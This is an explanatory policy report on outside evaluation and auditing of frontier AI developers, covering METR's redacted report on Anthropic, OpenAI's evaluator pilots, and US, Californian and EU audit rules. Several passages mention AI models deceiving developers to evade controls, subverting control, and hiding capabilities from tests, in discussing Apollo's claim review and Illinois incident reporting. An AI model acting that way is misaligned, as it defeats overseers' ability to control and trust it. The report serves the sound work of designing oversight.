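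Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October agreement. METR sent the company a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said the removed material was confidential information that could speed up other developers.

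Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so worsen the risk METR was worried about. He also said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and that the work was separate from the embedded evaluations and had begun well before them.

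The roadmap argument is serious, since a detailed list of what worked would be useful to a rival. It applies less well to evidence that only shows how fast the company is progressing. Outsiders can't judge which kind of information Anthropic removed more of, and METR says that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing sensitive information. Readers therefore can't learn from the report how METR's newer agreement will work. If Anthropic treats most information about training and computing as falling within one of its narrow categories, the next report could look much the same.

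### What can a reader still infer?

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, so a reader knows that Anthropic did not delete them. METR's statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, adds that the report has a table of the key evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says the table and the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so a reader can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence.

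The estimate of the pace requires the least trust from readers, because METR published the index result behind it. But the newest scores come from internal models that nobody outside can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had kept its old pace. If Anthropic releases these models, other evaluators can check their scores. METR also acknowledged that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, that it may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

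The report also shows METR's judgement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. An evaluator that wanted to alarm its readers or flatter Anthropic would have given the estimate more weight.

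The finding about bottlenecks is much harder to use, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it and METR itself had doubts. A reader who already trusts METR might think it slightly more likely that fast progress will continue, but has almost nothing to examine.

METR says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into a single picture. Publishing it might have strengthened the report's conclusion or started an argument. Mowshowitz supposes that the hidden evidence is stronger than what METR published, and reads the report as the part of the case that METR was allowed to make.

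A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the redactions could weaken the report as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half, and that METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. The report then raises the reader's probability to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If METR had published all its evidence, other researchers would probably catch some of its mistakes. If that cut the chance of a false report surviving from 20% to 5%, the probability would rise to about 87%.

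McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement is weak support for them because both were looking at the same data. The finding also doesn't clearly go against Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to list its shares when the report appeared, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Better evidence of METR's honesty is that its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration, so it's harder to suspect them of finding what they were looking for.

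Even a report with most of its evidence missing can put pressure on a company. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy. Readers can compare that analysis with METR's conclusions without seeing the hidden pages.

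METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. A second evaluator with access to the full 100 pages could reduce that reliance by reporting whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions, without giving anything to competitors. This would be a check like the one in Gujarat, where technicians repeated auditors' measurements. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

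### What METR asked for, and AEF-1

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR published a proposal for assessing developers' AI agents to understand the worst outcomes the agents could plausibly cause. Reuters reported that METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For its own experiments, METR would "ideally" have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

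A developer that accepted METR's proposal in full would get a better search, but METR's position was that even then the work would not give assurance of safety.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal for one training run. Its terms with Apollo and Transluce also let those evaluators describe their limits publicly, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is a small concession for a developer and very useful to readers. When an evaluator writes that it asked for the monitoring logs and didn't get them, readers know to give less weight to anything it says about monitoring.

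Evaluators also have their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. A shared list lets readers compare evaluators' terms, which is hard when every agreement is worded differently. An evaluator can document its conditions against AEF-1 without claiming that they were good.

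Developers don't have to offer AEF-1's conditions. The standard could still give evaluators more bargaining power if most of the competent ones refused to work on worse terms, because a developer would then struggle to find a less demanding evaluator. There are so few specialists that a handful of organisations could make this work. But one respected evaluator could undo it by accepting worse terms in return for unusual access, and might sincerely believe that some access was better than none.

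### Which demands do the agreements make?

Two of OpenAI's four pilots are claim reviews. In one, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo can reject a claim by finding one clear counterexample. To endorse the third claim, it would have to vouch for everything the models did over some period, which comes close to a bounded conclusion about their conduct. In the other, Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's tests are good enough to support the conclusions the company draws from them.

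METR's assessment of the large training run is closer to a test report, because METR searches one run for failures and can report what it finds. If METR also judges how serious those failures are for the company as a whole, it will be giving a risk opinion based on a single run. Goodfire doesn't have to vouch for anything, though it may publish results that amount to test reports.

Anthropic asks SecureBio for a claim review and METR's embedded team for a risk opinion. METR's November report was also a risk opinion, but it covered only one subject and gave its uncertainty in numbers. None of the agreements calls for a certificate of absence, or for a conclusion that a capability such as help with biological weapons is below a stated level for a stated period.

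## What do laws and official codes demand of evaluators?

A developer can usually end its contract with an evaluator, or decline to sign one. A legal duty to commission an outside audit would also bind developers that don't want an evaluator. The first such duty in the United States begins in Illinois on 1 January 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year earlier, and California's main law on frontier models don't directly require an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Both require large developers to publish a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

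The tables compare the main laws, codes and proposals. The last column of the first table matches each to the five demands, and a dash means no information.

| Text | Status | Who appoints the evaluator | What the evaluator must conclude | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | The developer, every year | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks | Claim review |
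| California AB 1405 | Law; compulsory registration from 2029 | Not fixed | What the audit found and could not cover; whether the company followed its own safety standards | Test report and claim review |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Nobody has to | Nothing specific, though the evaluator must be able to assess risks | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from 2027 | Nobody has to | Nothing | None |
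| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act | The developer | Results of model tests for each serious risk | Test report |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The developer, in a draft that preceded the bill | Whether the developer's framework, properly followed, adequately reduces catastrophic risk | Risk opinion |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | The company | — | Left open |

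| Text | Qualifications | Independence | Who sees the report | If the evaluator is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with frontier safety experts | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on the result | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Probably ordinary contract and negligence law |
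| California AB 1405 | Registration; a team that has the necessary skills between its members | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work | The audited company | Removal from the register for breaking its rules |
| California SB 813 | Technical staff and sound methods | Freedom from the assessed company's control; pay can't depend on the result | The state gets a yearly account of the evaluator's methods | Possible loss of designation for misconduct or incompetence |
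| EU code of practice | Expertise in the risk and in testing; secure systems | — | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's report on its model | — |
| FRONTIER Act | A government licence | — | — | Possible loss of the licence |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The audit rule in the Illinois law, SB 315, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model.

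The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. Suppose Heron's developer promises not to release the model if it answers more than 40% of a set of virology questions correctly. If Heron scores 22% and the developer releases it, the auditor can check that staff asked the questions, marked the answers properly and made the decision they had promised. The auditor doesn't need to know whether Heron could help someone make a weapon, or whether 40% was a sensible threshold.

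An auditor can answer this kind of question with records and interviews. But a developer with a lax framework can pass easily, while one that promises ten expert red-teamers and uses eight may have to explain the shortfall. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, since anyone can compare them and criticise a weak one.

The audit covers the whole section on frameworks. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Heron's developer had advertised that the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, its auditor might have the harder task of considering whether that was true. The clause exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances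 and made in good faith, so the auditor could ask whether the developer had good grounds for its claim, which is a much fairer question than whether the model lacks the capability.

The auditor must also report material departures from the rules, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Financial auditors make similar judgements. But the bill refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards", and nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier AI. The lead auditor must sign to certify the audit's results, and some readers will probably take the signature to mean that the model is safe.

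Latham & Watkins expect few organisations to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The law clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it excludes a business partner like Accenture. A partner can profit from a developer's success without owning any of it, and the earlier version of the bill doesn't define "financial interest".

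Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may make them read the material on its premises, restrict their note-taking and forbid them to keep copies. These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor later accused of carelessness in court would have few records to use in its defense.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.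 The officials who enforce the law may therefore know no more than the public does, and METR's November report on Anthropic shows that the public can be given very little evidence.

Evaluators' most worrying test results may not reach the state directly either. Under the earlier version, a developer must report within 72 hours if a model deceives it to evade its controls and the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty doesn't apply if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The exception is reasonable, because successful red-teaming would otherwise trigger many incident reports. But it leaves the state dependent on the developer's summaries of what its evaluators found.

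Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is only about two to three times the estimated cost of a basic AAL-1 audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

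### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, creates an official status for independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It may matter more later, because legislators could use the designation in another law that does impose such a requirement.

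The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI model and explain its own methods. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the outcome. This prevents the most obvious way to buy a good result, but developers can still shop around for a lenient IVO.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs and consider matters such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. METR's exposed server would have raised questions about cybersecurity. The list does not include honest mistakes, although the agency could treat a serious enough one as evidence of incompetence.

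The other law, AB 1405, regulates the people who conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or perform a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator would probably have to register if it checks whether the developer followed the framework required by California's frontier law, but probably not if it only tests whether Heron can break into a network.

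A registered auditor's report must describe the audit's scope, results and evidence, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also state the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. This last requirement would make it harder for auditors to hide how little they saw. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. If Heron's developer refused to hand over its monitoring logs, the auditor would have to record the refusal, but the developer might be the only one to read it.

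AB 1405's independence rules go further than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it can't audit systems it helped design or operate. A firm that built Heron's monitoring therefore couldn't audit it. The auditor's staff can't seek a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

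Licensed accountants automatically satisfy the law's reporting and independence rules if they cover the required subjects and follow their profession's standards. This should increase the supply of auditors. Accountancy standards also require competence, but they were not written to address hidden capabilities, so an accounting firm that audits Heron's developer will need people who understand what the company's tests can miss.

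California must put a notice on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. Customers are much more likely to see the number than the notice, and some will assume the state has vouched for the auditor's work.

### Two exceptions in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each serious, or "systemic", risk.

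The evaluators supply results, so in terms of the five demands, this is a test report. The developer, which knows the model best and profits from releasing it, is responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the risk in question. This avoids repeating expensive tests after every small update. But the developer's own comparison might miss a hidden capability, so a developer could apply the exception in good faith to a model that needed outside testing.

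The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some exception like this is fair because there are so few specialists. But a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, especially if evaluators start to insist on the minimum conditions in AEF-1. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms offered, as well as evidence that no evaluator accepted them.

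### What does the FRONTIER Act add?

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives, which referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that its central rule would have licensed IVOs assess whether each "very large" developer has a framework that, when followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk.

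This requires a much stronger statement than the Illinois audit does. An Illinois auditor can accept Heron's 40% threshold and check whether the developer respected it. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether 40% was low enough, whether the questions would reveal a hidden capability, and whether the planned safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The IVO would therefore be giving an opinion on risk, even if its report mentioned only the framework.

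The words "when followed properly" usefully limit the opinion, because an IVO could call a plan adequate without promising that the developer's managers will carry it out. But readers would also need to know whether the managers followed the plan, since a plan for continuous monitoring doesn't reduce risk while the monitoring is off.

According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so private evaluators would not be the only ones with the power to stop a model. The bill would also override new state requirements on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to the same summary. If Congress passed it soon, Illinois developers might never undergo a state audit.

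A June discussion draft went further in protecting evaluators. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it includes audits twice a year and a liability shield for the IVOs that conduct them. With such a shield, the threat of losing their licence would have to be auditors' main incentive to be careful.

The White House accord of September is much less specific. Its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator could mean working with a team that tests models for months or a firm that reviews paperwork for a week. A company could keep that promise with any of the first four kinds of statement.

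### How the IVO model is supposed to work

The FRONTIER Act belongs to a family of proposals that give private verifiers a public role. Scholl describes the version promoted by Andrew Freedman of Fathom, and notes its resemblance to an idea from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as an adequately low risk of catastrophe, without prescribing the tests.
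2. It licenses private organisations that appear able to verify that outcome.
3. A developer that opts in chooses one of them and seeks certification.
4. A certified developer gains partial protection from certain kinds of lawsuits.
5. The government withdraws the licence of a verifier that fails to ensure the outcome.

In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalize developers. Scholl considers it a weakness that Fathom's plan lacks such penalties. If a verifier's only serious sanction is to stop certifying a client, it loses income whenever it uses that sanction.

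California considered something close to the full model before enacting a small part of it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how successive drafts reduced the legal benefit of certification. At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat an injury claim by showing that its AI model was certified at the time. A later draft would have had courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim.

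Suppose someone uses Heron in an attack and a victim sues its developer. Under the original draft, an IVO's mistake might have ended the case. Under the enacted law, the developer can show the court a favourable audit, and the victim's lawyers can attack the tests behind it. The change gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but also makes an unreliable certificate less useful to them.

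Legislators also reduced what IVOs would have to establish. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (July 2026) analysed a draft with two official standards. Auditors would have used a minimum standard to check compliance with state law, and IVOs an advanced one to identify models that substantially exceeded it. An IVO would have needed to be able to verify that a model had achieved "and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. No evaluator can verify a model's future risk in that way. The enacted law requires only that IVOs be able to assess risks and explain their methods, which evaluators can honestly claim to do.

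The resulting scheme provides for designated verifiers, but it sets no outcome for them to verify, does not require developers to use them, and gives little legal protection to developers that do. Virginia has been even more cautious. DLA Piper reports that the state's SB 384 directs officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible.

### Would verifiers compete on safety or on price?

Hadfield and Clark argue for private verifiers because legislators lack the knowledge to write detailed technical rules, and companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. A market for verification would let elected governments choose the goals while specialists look for better ways to reach them. Freedman adds that separate verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them.

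Fathom makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, under which competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The speed of AI development supports this argument. METR's enlarged set of software tasks was too easy for some models within four months, so a statute that prescribed particular tasks in 2026 would probably be out of date before its first enforcement case.

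Scholl doubts that competition would make verifiers more rigorous. If developers choose their verifier, they will favor one that meets the government's minimum quickly and cheaply over one that invents a more thorough test. Customers may not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because they could be inside when it burns, but a company that buys an AI service may prefer useful features to protection from a pandemic that would mostly harm others. He sees the same incentives in the credit-rating agencies before 2008. He also argues that separate verifiers wouldn't keep facts out of politics, since evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept their safety from becoming a political issue.

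Fathom suggests that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". For rare disasters, this would be a very slow way to identify bad verifiers. Suppose a poor verifier wrongly approves a model that causes a catastrophe in 1 of 200 assessments, and a good one does so in 1 of 1,000. If each does 20 assessments a year for five years, the good verifier has about a 90% chance of never approving such a model, and the poor one has about a 61% chance. The regulator would usually be unable to tell them apart until after a catastrophe.

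Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the easiest verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive better methods, but the government could preserve competition by assigning verifiers at random while giving more assignments to those that catch more planted capabilities in blind tests. Verifiers would then win work from the regulator by finding dangers, rather than from developers by being quick. The scheme would need a public body skilled enough to prepare the blind tests.

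Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists mainly to satisfy the law. Evaluators can then struggle to persuade managers to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's auditor laws, worries more about voluntary testing that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it.

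Both are plausible, and which matters more depends on the task. If the law requires a developer to report serious incidents within three days, a developer that does the minimum still does what legislators wanted. Looking for a hidden capability is different. Nobody can write down in advance how much ingenuity is enough, so even a law that requires 20 days of testing can't easily require testers to use that time well.

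Legally required audits could make some evaluations worse if developers substituted them for voluntary evaluations. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish without approval, whereas under Illinois law the developer handles publication and redaction. Legislators could avoid lowering the standard by stating that the required audit is a minimum and by protecting evaluators who publish more.

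Anthropic's legislative proposal, which the committee's analysis quotes at length, is more demanding in this respect than the Illinois law. Developers would have to give an independent evaluator an unredacted risk report, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, state any disagreement with its key claims, and give its own assessment of the main risks. It would have to protect confidential information, including details of model architecture, but could otherwise criticise the developer's conduct. This combines a claim review with a risk opinion. Anthropic's November redactions suggest that how much the evaluator could publish would depend heavily on who decides what is confidential.

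### Could the government do the testing?

Public bodies could test models themselves. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

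Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance if a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it has complied. The Office can therefore check a developer's report without having to test every model.

A government laboratory faces the same technical limits as a private one. Legal authority to test Heron for an ability doesn't enable the laboratory to prove that Heron lacks it. The laboratory may have classified information and doesn't need developers' fees, but it is open to political pressure.

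The greatest difference is who makes the final decision. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed requiring developers to submit them to testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and release would depend on meeting high safety standards. If a public agency decides on release, the evaluator can report exactly what it found and what remains uncertain, and the agency can decide whether the uncertainty is acceptable. If release instead depends on a private verifier's certificate, the verifier must give something close to a yes or no on the same uncertain evidence.

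Public testing would be more expensive for taxpayers, though perhaps by less than supporters of IVOs suggest. A government that licenses verifiers still needs enough specialists to judge their work, and those specialists would make up much of the staff required to run tests. The government could have them retest a random sample of the models that verifiers had approved, which would be cheaper than testing everything and would give verifiers a reason to be careful.

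### Embedding and audit standards in California

Newsom also assembled a group of experts to report in November 2026 on two questions that the California laws leave open. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the questions are whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

Requiring developers to embed evaluators would probably take new legislation, because SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to hire anyone. Legislators would also have to decide who chooses the evaluators, which employees they can talk to and who controls redactions, which Anthropic and OpenAI currently settle by contract. If the law required only that evaluators work in the developer's offices, a developer could comply while telling them very little.

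Audit standards could have effects beyond California. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and Illinois auditors will need standards to follow in 2028. The easiest standards to write would cover record-keeping, access and checks on whether a company followed its own rules. For hidden capabilities, a useful standard could require auditors to publish how often they find ones planted deliberately to test them, but setting a pass mark would mean deciding how many missed dangers the public should accept.
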